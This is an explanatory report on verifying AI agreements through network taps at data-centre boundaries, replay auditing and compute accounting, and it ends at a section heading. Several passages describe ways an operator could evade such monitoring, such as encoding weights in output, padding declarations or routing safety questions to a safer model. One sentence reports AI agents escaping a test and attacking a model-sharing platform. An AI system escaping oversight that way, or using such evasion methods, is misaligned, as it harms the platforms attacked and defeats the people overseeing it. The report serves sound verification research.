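# Verifying AI Commitments by Monitoring Data Centre Boundaries and Inference APIs

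## What a data centre's boundary can reveal about AI commitments

Boundary monitoring is a proposed way to check promises about AI. For example, a government or company that operates a data centre might promise to train no model above a certain size, or to offer only models that have passed agreed safety tests. A second party that does not trust the operator puts recording devices on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world. It later checks whether the recorded traffic fits the operator's account of what the machines were doing. So far the method exists as designs and small pilots.

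Verification is needed because a state or company that restrains itself alone is left at a disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state which develops AI carefully while its rival does not may face the same hazards from the rival's systems, and will also have weakened its own industry. Companies are in a similar position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a real pause would require several leading labs, in several countries, to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026 asking for tools, built with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown.

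Arms control has faced a similar problem. The same type of centrifuge makes uranium for power stations and for bombs, depending on how long it runs and in what configuration, and from 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on international inspectors to tell the two uses apart. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, drew the parallel with AI, where a permitted training run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre therefore learns how much computing power the operator has, but almost nothing about how the operator uses it.

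### Inside an AI data centre

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To set them, chips run examples through the model, measure the error, and calculate what small change to each weight would reduce it. They then apply these corrections, together called the gradient, and repeat the process. In 2023, Shavit described large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, over thousands or millions of updates. By early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, frontier training was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. These chips are called accelerators, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Because they train the same model together, they must keep exchanging gradients, which creates very heavy traffic on the cables between them.

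Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed. The model takes in text as tokens, short pieces of about four characters each in English. It produces its answer one token at a time, computing each from the input and the tokens it has already produced. Customers' software uses the model through an inference API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers.

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The customer's software encrypts the text and sends it over the internet to a router at the edge of the data centre. A gateway inside decrypts it (some operators do this earlier, at a site nearer the customer), and the internal network passes the request to a group of accelerators that hold the model's weights. The accelerators process the whole contract, then generate the summary, which goes back the same way. Chat services usually send each token as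 soon as it is generated, wrapped in a small structured message that includes an identifier, a time and the model's name, so most of the data leaving a busy chat service is this wrapping. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, counted 228 characters in one such message, whose only content was the word "Hello".

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples of claims that an outsider might want to check: that certain machines do inference but no training, that they serve a specific model that has passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

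### Why look at the boundary

An operator runs its accelerators remotely, so it has to send instructions and data in and get results out. If the site is otherwise sealed, all of this traffic crosses its boundary. Cankaya says that a perfect record of that traffic, with no significant hidden messages in it, would in principle make every other network monitor unnecessary.

The boundary is also a convenient place to monitor traffic, because the traffic leaves the building on a few optical fibres and there is much less of it than inside. Cankaya estimates that a standard block of 256 accelerators exchanges less than one gigabit a second with its customers at full load. The cables that could join the same block to others for a large training run have a capacity of about 205 terabits a second, over 250,000 times as much. A recorder may therefore be able to fingerprint all the traffic at the boundary,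 but only a sample of the traffic inside the training network.

Monitoring the boundary can miss the gradients of a forbidden training run, because they need never leave the building. The evidence of training available there is indirect. It consists of the commands that start the job, the data that come in, the weights if anyone sends them out, and any gap between the site's computing capacity and the work that the recorded answers account for. Evidence of inference is more direct, since the answers themselves pass through the recorder.

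"Otherwise sealed" is also a large assumption, since a second cable, a radio transmitter or a disk in a technician's pocket would defeat the scheme. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed design so far for a boundary recorder in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They simply require that someone keep the facility under physical watch, and they concede that nobody is likely to stop single bits from slipping out. A secret computation whose useful result is one word would therefore be very hard to catch at the boundary, while a new model or a steady supply of answers would require smuggling out far more data.

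Baker and colleagues give three reasons why it is not enough to test an operator's public product as a customer could. Such tests miss deployments that are not public, such as a disinformation operation or a system for cyberattacks. A dishonest operator may recognise the tester and serve a better-behaved model. And testers can learn little from a model's behaviour about how its developer trained it. A boundary recorder deals with the first problem, at least for data centres whose location is known, because it records exchanges with secret users as well as paying ones. It eases the second, since the operator cannot tell in advance which of millions of exchanges an auditor will pick. It helps much less with the third.

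### Prover, verifier and a record that nobody can rewrite

The literature uses two terms from computer security. The prover runs the data centre and must show that it keeps the commitment, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. The verifier could be a regulator checking a company, or two rival states could check each other. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* plans for the worst case, in which each side is a government acting together with all its domestic companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. In that case, a workable system has to stop a prover that wants to break the rules unnoticed and a verifier that wants to use the inspection to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

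The prover first makes a declaration, which is its own record of which models, data and code ran on which chips, and when. Rivals would like to steal much of that record, so the prover will not simply hand it over. But if the record stays with the prover, the prover can rewrite it before any audit.

A commitment hash gets round this. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, a trivial change gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to compute the data back from the string. Take the common function SHA-256 and the one-word answer "Hello". Its hash begins 185f8db3. The recorder computes this as the answer leaves the building, and the verifier files it away. A month later the verifier asks for the data behind that entry, and the prover, who has tampered with the log, produces "hello" with a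 small h. The hash of that begins 2cf24dba. The verifier now knows that the record has changed, although it held nothing but a string of characters in the meantime. (A real system would hash longer stretches of traffic, since anyone can guess a single word by hashing the dictionary.)

In Cankaya's procedure, the prover first declares its work. Taps then observe the traffic, and the verifier receives hashes of it. Later, the two sides check a selection of the traffic against the declaration inside an isolated set of machines that releases only an agreed verdict. The hashes commit the prover to a record of the traffic, but they don't establish which model produced an answer. To check that, the auditors must replay the computation and compare the outputs.

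### A cheat who has to stay hidden

No one expects such a system to stop every violation. The usual assumption, which Shavit already made in 2023, is that the prover is a "covert adversary": it would gladly break the rule, but only if it can go on looking compliant. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea, and *A system overview* puts their condition for deterrence simply. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

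p × C > G.

If the loss from being discovered is ten times what the cheat hopes to gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter cheating. Repetition also helps the verifier. If a violation takes 300 separate acts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A covert violator has to avoid detection every time, unlike an ordinary attacker, who needs to get in only once, so checking a random sample can be worthwhile.

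That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which favours the verifier. The same draft notes that a state can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in private until it has an attack that works reliably, after which 300 attempts may be hardly riskier than one. Ambiguity also weakens C. A hash mismatch might be evidence of cheating, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, and a prover who can plausibly blame the equipment faces little penalty when caught. But a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will also wreck the agreement.

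G is the harder quantity to deal with, because even certain detection (p = 1) would not deter a state that values the prize above the penalty. Detecting a violation early matters as much as detecting it with certainty. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for warnings that arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Such warnings reduce G because the other parties can respond while the secret project is still unfinished.

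### An example data centre

Cankaya and colleagues work out one of their estimates for a site of 200,000 GPUs, and the same site will serve here as a running example. It is a realistic size: Colossus 1, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, has that many. Each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, so the site as a whole produces

200,000 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens a second,

or about 35 trillion a day. The figure of 2,000 rounds up a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose servers of eight GPUs each averaged about 14,800 output tokens a second, or 1,850 per GPU. Those were chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which later chips have overtaken.

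At about 200 bytes per streamed token, 400 million tokens a second come to 80 gigabytes a second, or 640 gigabits. Cankaya estimates roughly 600 gigabits a second for a site of the same size, assuming that some servers are set aside to read prompts and that each token takes 250 bytes. Both estimates start from DeepSeek's figures, so they are not independent. Both also assume that the site serves only chat, runs at full load and sends each token in its own message. Real traffic could be lower if the operator sends tokens in batches, or higher if the links also carry bulk data unrelated to customers.

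Still, the number helps in judging scale. Unmonitored links of that capacity could carry a model's weights out in 12.5 seconds if they filled one terabyte. If the recorder saw only 100 million tokens a second from a site whose operator claimed it was busy with chat, the verifier would want to know how the other three quarters of the capacity was being used.

### How the idea developed

Amodo dates the field to 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security and cryptography to make claims about AI development checkable. Three years later, Shavit's paper proposed a concrete scheme for checking training runs from inside the chips. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory. The operator would keep a transcript of the training, and inspectors would test whether the training it described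 would produce those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that once somebody had trained a forbidden model, copies of it could spread and run undetected.

Surveys published in 2024 widened the choice of verification methods. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres, including satellite images, customs data, whistleblowers, inspections and reporting by the chips themselves. None of them records a data centre's network traffic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips and the outside, because sending text answers needs little of it and exchanging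 gradients needs a great deal. They also discussed compute accounting, in which an operator shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. Current designs still use both ideas.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six independent layers of verification. One uses network taps, another uses security features in the chips, a third uses analogue sensors such as power meters, and the other three rely on people. Taps are attractive because engineers can add them to existing data centres. A scheme built into the chips may have to wait for new chips, and both sides must then trust whoever made them.

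AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from August 2026, disputes that new devices are necessary. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages, code and computing logs. Such low-tech methods could start much sooner, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors read the correspondence of its most valuable companies. The argument for using hashes and taps instead depends largely on the guess that governments will refuse.

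Cankaya and colleagues start from that guess. Their 2026 design records the boundary traffic without any processor that both sides must trust, but it has not yet been tested in hardware. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, and the design addresses two of them: checking that declared work ran as claimed and that known data centres are fully accounted for. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to other methods to check whether the declared work obeys the rule and whether there are undeclared data centres.

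## Dividing a commitment into subgoals that can be checked

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, judges a state's declaration on two counts: whether it is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues started from that pair and found that AI needed a finer division. An operator can lie about what its chips did. It can also tell the truth about something forbidden, for instance by listing training data that contain banned biological sequences and hoping that nobody looks. And it can leave work out of the declaration altogether, either on machines that the verifier knows about or on machines that it does not. Each of these evasions has its own subgoal:

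- 1A: the declared work ran as the prover claimed.
- 1B: the declared work obeys the rule.
- 2A: the prover has declared every large use of the data centres that the verifier knows about.
- 2B: the prover has no hidden computing large enough to matter.

"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, roughly what it takes to develop a leading model. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out smaller uses. A hundred gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, so a regime that tried to account for a few dozen chips would have to track consumer hardware. Subgoal 1A covers inference and non-AI work, such as physics simulations, as well as training. Subgoal 2B covers hidden chips at declared sites as well as secret buildings, so an operator that declares 200,000 accelerators and keeps another 10,000 in a locked room on the same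 site has failed it.

### Why the four together are enough

If subgoals 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B all hold, then every large use of AI chips by the prover obeyed the rule. 2B means that each such use ran on machines the verifier knows about, so by 2A the prover declared it. The declaration describes the use truthfully by 1A, and what it describes obeys the rule by 1B.

If a verifier is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and the chances of error are independent, the verifier can be only about 81 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.95⁴). Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent as a level that a verifier might accept. To reach that level, the verifier would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of each claim.

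If any one of these checks were missing, verification would fail in a specific way. Without 1A, the operator of the example data centre could declare that its 200,000 accelerators were serving a harmless model while they served a dangerous one. Without 1B, it could declare the dangerous model honestly, since nobody would compare the declaration with the rule. Without 2A, it could truthfully declare the work of 150,000 accelerators and train a secret model on the other 50,000. Without 2B, it could follow the rule at the inspected site and do the forbidden work at another.

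A prover that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the checks, and will pick the one most likely to fail. Suppose a regime would detect a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five. A careful prover would build the hidden data centre, so the regime's chance of detecting the cheating is one in five. Baker and colleagues add that cost can change this choice, since a second site may be so expensive that the prover prefers to risk a false declaration.

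Small violations can also add up. Suppose an agreement forbids the undeclared use of 10,000 accelerators or more. The operator of the example data centre diverts 6,000 of its 200,000 and puts another 6,000 in a warehouse. Each group is below the limit, but the total of 12,000 exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check, so that two violations just under the halved threshold still total less than the full limit. The verifier would then have to notice 5,000 missing accelerators, or 2.5 per cent of the site's total, and Baker and colleagues concede that methods which observe chips from outside suit agreements that can tolerate significant error bars.

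### Narrower promises need fewer checks

Verifying a promise that covers everything an operator develops and deploys takes more resources than verifying a narrower one. Baker and colleagues work out what verifying several narrower promises would require.

| Promise | Checks it needs |
|---|---|
| Own no more than a set amount of AI computing | A declaration of the chips owned, and 2B |
| Serve customers the model they were promised | 1A |
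| Develop no model of a forbidden kind | All four, but 1A and 1B only for chips that do development |
| Deploy no model of a forbidden kind | All four, but 1A and 1B only for chips that do deployment |
| Neither develop nor deploy anything forbidden | All four, for every large use |

Compliance with a cap on chip ownership does not depend on how the operator uses its chips, so an operator under the cap can train or serve whatever it likes. The verifier checks compliance by asking for a list of chips and then looking for chips that are not on it, and boundary taps do not help with either task.

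A promise that something will happen also takes little work to check. An operator that has promised to run a particular model, rather than a cheaper substitute, has to prove only that it ran that model. Nothing else its chips were doing can make the claim false, so 1A is enough.

A ban has to hold for every chip, so the verifier again needs the completeness checks. But if the ban covers only certain kinds of development, the verifier does not have to examine every claim about deployment. Suppose the operator of the example data centre declares 150,000 accelerators for inference and 50,000 for training. The verifier has to establish that the 150,000 were not training, and can then apply 1A and 1B to the 50,000 that were. It does not need to find out which model produced any given answer. A cloud provider might sort the jobs by outside measurements such as power draw, or engineers might lock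 the chips into groups that are impractical for training. Baker and colleagues warn that this sorting is coarse, and that it may become less informative as developers use more inference to generate text for training other models.

### One rule taken through all four

One example is the rule that only models that have passed an agreed test may be widely deployed. The operator of the example data centre declares that 150,000 accelerators are serving model A, which passed the test in March, and that 50,000 are training its successor, model B, which nobody has tested yet.

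For 1A, the verifier needs evidence that customers' answers came from A. The declaration includes a hash of A's weights, and the boundary recorder has fixed the answers with its own hashes. Auditors replay a random sample of the recorded answers inside the auditing environment, using weights that match the declared hash. They also have to examine the code that serves the model because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a prover could write code that sends safety-related questions to a safer model and everything else to the dangerous one. Since the rule concerns deployment, the auditors do not need to examine B's training data or code, as long as they can tell that those 50,000 accelerators are not serving B to anyone.

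Subgoal 1B requires a test result for the same weights. If the auditors test one file and replay answers with another, the operator can submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one, so both checks must use weights with the same hash. The auditors also need to know that A passed before its deployment began. They could run the test themselves in the auditing environment, including some questions that the operator has never seen. Traffic records cannot replace this test, because even a perfect log shows only what A said to customers, and the agreed test may cover abilities that no customer asked for.

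The operator might secretly let selected customers use B. The 50,000 accelerators it declared as training could produce 100 million tokens a second, or 8.6 trillion a day, which is wide deployment by any standard. To rule this out (2A), the verifier must confirm that every recorded answer belongs to a declared job and that the total stays within the 300 million tokens a second that 150,000 accelerators can produce. Use inside the company is harder to verify, because very little crosses the boundary if B writes code for the operator's own engineers or runs experiments that never leave the building. Whether such work counts as wide deployment depends on how the negotiators wrote the rule.

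Finally, the operator could serve B from somewhere else. Evidence against this (2B) comes from tracing chips from the factory to their declared locations, from inspections, and from people who know of another site. The boundary record helps a little if the operator trained B in the example data centre, because B's weights would have to leave before another site could use them, and a file of that size is hard to hide in monitored traffic. It doesn't help if the operator also trained B at the hidden site.

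### Six layers, and how independent they are

Each of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe has at least one method for every subgoal, so that a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three of the layers are technical:

| Layer | Did it run as declared? (1A) | Does it obey the rule? (1B) | Is anything missing from known sites? (2A) | Are there hidden sites? (2B) |
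|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Certificates that the chips sign | Tests run on the chips | A complete count of certificates | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Traffic compared with the declared job | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Traffic compared with all declared jobs | Tracing chips, or locked servers |
| Analogue sensors | Replay of a sample | Tests on separate, trusted chips | Measured computing compared with declared computing | Tracing chips, or locked servers |

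The chip features depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would record which code and data produced each result and sign the record. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so the verifier does not have to trust the prover's chips. For instance, the verifier uses a sensor's readings of power draw to estimate how much computing took place.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each applies to all four subgoals, because anyone who helped to falsify a declaration or build a secret site would know about it. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254.

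Baker and colleagues describe the six as "largely independent", but their analysis gives several reasons to count fewer. The network-tap layer relies on another method to find hidden data centres, because nobody can tap an undiscovered site, and the sensor layer relies on another method too. Both layers also test models on the same kind of separate, trusted cluster. If the prover corrupted the chips in that cluster, for instance through a hidden flaw built in by their maker, it would weaken both layers. Chips that refuse forbidden work are only partly a separate answer to 2B, because inspectors must first find the factories that make the chips, and perhaps the older chips that lack the feature, largely by non-technical means.

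How much a tap can record also depends on where it is placed. A tap on each chip's own connections could record nearly everything the chip exchanges, but those links carry terabytes a second and engineers would have to redesign the hardware around them. Taps between servers handle about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to fit, but they capture less. Baker and colleagues think they may serve more as a supplement to replay than as a guarantee on their own. That caution applies even more to a tap at the data centre's boundary, which is further from the chips.

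Inside the sensor layer, the checks for 1A and 2A depend on each other. Replay establishes that a declared job gives the declared output. A prover with plenty of spare computing might be able to forge a job that survives replay, so auditors need the accounting to show that there was no such spare computing. But the accounting adds up the computing that declared jobs used, and it can rely on those jobs only because replay has confirmed them. The weak point is a padded declaration. An operator that ran a job once but claims to have run it three times can show a genuine output and use the chip-hours of the two invented runs to hide other work. Auditors can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect more trouble from code that contains useless calculations, which the operator declares but never performs.

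The personnel layers also share a weakness, because a state can confine the work to a small, loyal and closely watched group. This makes whistleblowing and interviews fail together, and makes it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to recruit an informant. Suppose each of these three layers has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. At least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time if they were independent, but only 50 per cent of the time if all three depended on whether someone in the group talked. The real figure should lie somewhere between, since intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers. The group may get smaller as AI takes over engineering work, although people will probably still build and maintain the data centres.

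In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the University of Oxford in the same month as the RAND paper, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate personnel methods lower than Baker and colleagues do. Harack and colleagues consider these methods too unreliable, and too risky for the prover's secrets, to verify an agreement alone, but useful alongside other methods. For independent checks, they would use two technical systems with different foundations, one relying on security features already in the chips and the other on hardware in the network.

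So there are probably closer to three independent sources of evidence than six: the chips, the outside devices together with the cluster that analyses their records, and people. But overlap between layers can also help, because an attack on the technical layers creates new potential whistleblowers. A state would need help from staff at a chip factory to swap in a doctored design, and a specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about such a change.

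### Other ways to divide the problem

Eight months before the RAND paper, Scher and Thiergart divided the subject into three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that evaluations of models are authentic. Locating chips corresponds to 2B. The training goal is close to 2A but specifies a particular rule. The evaluation goal combines 1B with the part of 1A that links the tested model to the deployed one.

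The two schemes differ over a rule about deployment. If all three of Scher and Thiergart's goals were achieved, a verifier of the example data centre would know where the chips were, that they had not trained anything very large, and that A was the model tested. The verifier would not know whether A was the only model in service. Scher and Thiergart recognise this gap. They say that monitoring inference is critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the verifier must know of every copy of the model in use. They also say that they chose their goals to illustrate the available methods, not because those goals are the most desirable. The more ambitious aims they list include requiring all frontier development to follow a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

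For a limit on training alone, their division is simpler. It also leads naturally to hardware that would make some checks unnecessary. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in March 2026, recommends chips designed to do only inference. If the 150,000 inference accelerators in the example were of that kind, nobody would have to keep checking that they were not training models. The inference chips now on the market do not meet this standard. MIRI expects that they would train models inefficiently, if at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway.

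Harack and colleagues begin with the agreements that states might want and ask how far each could be verified today and after five years of serious effort. They sort these agreements into five families: sharing knowledge, sharing resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulation. States could already verify a joint project, because its members would normally receive enough information to see how it used their money and chips. They could also verify a transfer of chips if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after the five years. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

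Only the regulation of data centres needs anything like all four subgoals. Verifying knowledge sharing requires answering only the IAEA's two questions, in a slightly different form. Harack and colleagues ask whether the information is "authentic" and complete. They prefer "authentic" to "correct" because a state can honestly hand over findings that later turn out to be wrong. Subgoal 1A similarly establishes that a model produced an answer, but not whether the answer was true.

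The two 2025 papers also differ over which sites need checking. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips, though they count a scattered collection of chips under one owner as a single cluster. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, 2A requires a recorder or some other check at every small data centre, not just at a few giant sites.

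### What the boundary record contributes

Cankaya and colleagues place their recorder at level 2 of a four-level pipeline that runs from the guarded site to a verdict on compliance. The recorder supplies the verifier with hashes, and its design assumes a physically sealed site. Level 3 is the replay of a sample in a secure cluster, and level 4 is the judgement on whether the work obeyed the rule (1B). They designed only the level 2 device.

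The record is most directly relevant to 2A because it covers every answer that leaves through the monitored links, whether or not the prover declares it. If the verifier picks a hash and the prover cannot match it to a declared job, an undeclared output has left through those links.

For 1A, the record provides the data for replay. Without the hashes, replay would be much weaker evidence, because the prover could run the approved model afterwards and present the new answers as the original ones.

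Even for 2A the boundary leaves a large gap, since an operator can do secret work inside as long as the results stay there. Cankaya and colleagues expect repeated replays to close part of this gap through compute accounting, provided that the declared jobs used nearly all of the site's capacity. Suppose replay confirms the declared answers, and they average 360 million tokens a second out of a possible 400 million. The unexplained tenth is the capacity of 20,000 accelerators, and Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3, a leading open model of 2024. An operator could therefore account for nine tenths of the example data centre's capacity and still have room for a training run on that scale.

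A real service would leave more room than that, since demand falls at night and some accelerators sit idle. From the boundary, an idle accelerator looks the same as one running a secret job whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues accept this and call for further checks on how much computing took place, such as taps on the internal network.

In discussing chip features, Baker and colleagues raise another difficulty that applies equally here. A verifier cannot assume that a cluster's output is what it appears to be, because a prover could encode the weights of a forbidden model in harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues therefore also want evidence of what happens inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues try to use the gateway device to block as many of these ways of hiding data as they can.

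### Whether the rule reduces the risk

A prover could pass all four checks and still deploy a dangerous model. In the example, the verifier may establish beyond doubt that model A passed the agreed test and that no other model was in service. But if the test failed to reveal that A can help someone make a pathogen, the prover has kept its commitment without making the public safer. This is a serious possibility because, as MIRI observes, AI systems' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them as of 2026.

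Baker and colleagues leave this problem out of their framework and assume that someone has already turned the political aim into a measurable property of models, data or code, such as a maximum number of training operations or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart similarly use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because, they argue, the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify anything more closely tied to danger.

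Stand-ins like these also become outdated as chips get faster and training methods more efficient. A limit on training operations that rules out dangerous models one year may allow them a few years later. Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification scheme could prevent a given capability from spreading indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Their threshold has a similar weakness, since they concede that a leading model may not need to run on thousands of chips to do harm. They recommend setting cautious thresholds where a precise rule is impossible, and reviewing them regularly as understanding improves.

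## Writing the rule and the declaration

A verifier can check a rule only if evidence could show that the prover broke it. Few public promises about AI are that definite. Politicians and AI companies have become more open to "pacing" AI, which means choosing how fast to develop it, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what that would involve.

### The White House accord

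On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

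The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives reports from all three. When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally binding".

It is hard to see how a company could break a promise in that form. If Google never hired an auditor, its chief executive could still truthfully claim to believe that it should. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" as unfalsifiable and put "will" or "shall" instead. CFIUS can attach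 conditions to foreign investments that threaten national security, and by law the conditions it negotiates must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

The full text, which the blog thezvi reproduces, ends with the firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". But firmer wording would not be enough, because nobody has defined "robust" controls and each company decides what it intends its models to do. The signatories also didn't specify who would do the auditing or how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, so each of the six companies could pass a different test.

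In CFIUS's terms, the clause on the board committee is verifiable but may not be effective. An outsider could at least find out whether a company has the committee. However, thezvi points out that OpenAI already had one in July 2026, when hundreds of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The committee either did not hear what it needed to or failed to act.

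A checkable version of the first layer might read: "No customer will receive an answer from a model until the company has run test T on the model's weights and given the auditor the result." A single recorded answer would prove a breach if replay traced it to weights for which the auditor had no result. The drafters would still have to decide whether a slightly retrained copy needs a new test. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests regulating developers or "model families" in such cases, since putting several similar models through the same requirements may be impractical.

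### Rules that evidence can contradict

The forecasting group AI Futures Project gives more definite rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds a cap on AI research, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists rules that rival states might adopt. The table pairs examples from all these sources with the kind of evidence that would reveal a breach.

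| Type of rule | Example | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a use | At most 10% of computing goes to AI research and development | Research jobs that add up to more than 10% |
| Floor for a use | At least 70% of computing serves outside customers | Too few recorded answers to account for 70% |
| Age of model | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | A research job that a newer model launched |
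| Approved models | Nobody uses an unlisted model, even inside the company | An answer that no listed model reproduces |
| Forbidden uses | Nobody uses AI for covert influence campaigns | A recorded exchange that served such a campaign |
| Ceiling on risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Outside assessors' estimates |

Setting the floor at 100 per cent, so that all computing serves outside customers, amounts to a pause because it leaves none for training. It is also one of the easiest rules to state, and AI Futures Project recommends it as a stopgap while auditors prepare for more complicated ones.

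Drafters can sometimes replace a question that an auditor would struggle to answer with an easier one. AI Futures Project would like companies to use perhaps 25 per cent of their computing for safety research, but doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Its proposed rule therefore requires the company to publish the code and results of everything it does with that 25 per cent, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this computing to make its models more capable would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. The auditor mainly has to check that the company published the work. However, researchers may avoid testing the company's best models and methods for fear of revealing them.

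The ceiling on risk comes closest to what most people want from regulation, and AI Futures Project considers it the best rule if competent assessors exist. It is also the hardest to check. If one assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.5 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent, no log or recording will show which is right, and a government could use a friendly or hostile assessor to favour one company over another. Corruption is easier to expose under a limit on computing, because the company either stayed within the limit or did not.

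### Treaty, contract or voluntary disclosure

The same rule may need different wording depending on who checks it. In a treaty between rivals, the verifier sees only hashes and an agreed verdict, and its inspectors cannot ask an engineer what a job was for. The two governments must therefore agree on every definition in advance, in enough detail for software in the auditing environment to apply it. A rule like "Only these twelve models may answer requests" suits such a treaty far better than "no reckless research". The governments also need a procedure for faults, with agreed stages of further disclosure, to determine whether a failed check was due to error or cheating.

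David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judges that the technical tools are not ready and that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down. A rule that the machines stay off would require the parties to declare very little. The detailed rules would matter once the parties wanted to switch the machines back on.

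Under a law or a contract with an outside auditor, the wording can leave more to judgement because the auditor may work inside the company, read its code and question its staff. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country, and that protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. But American companies cannot safely write such limits into an agreement among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which violates antitrust law. Existing legal exemptions give only partial protection.

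Voluntary disclosure can begin at once, but the company chooses the rule and can change it. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 it described this as a commitment to AI safety in general. Without an agreed definition and a log, outsiders could not tell whether it had kept either version. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, gives another example, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Outsiders can still check a voluntary promise with such an exception if the company has to announce, with a date, that it is using the exception.

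### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

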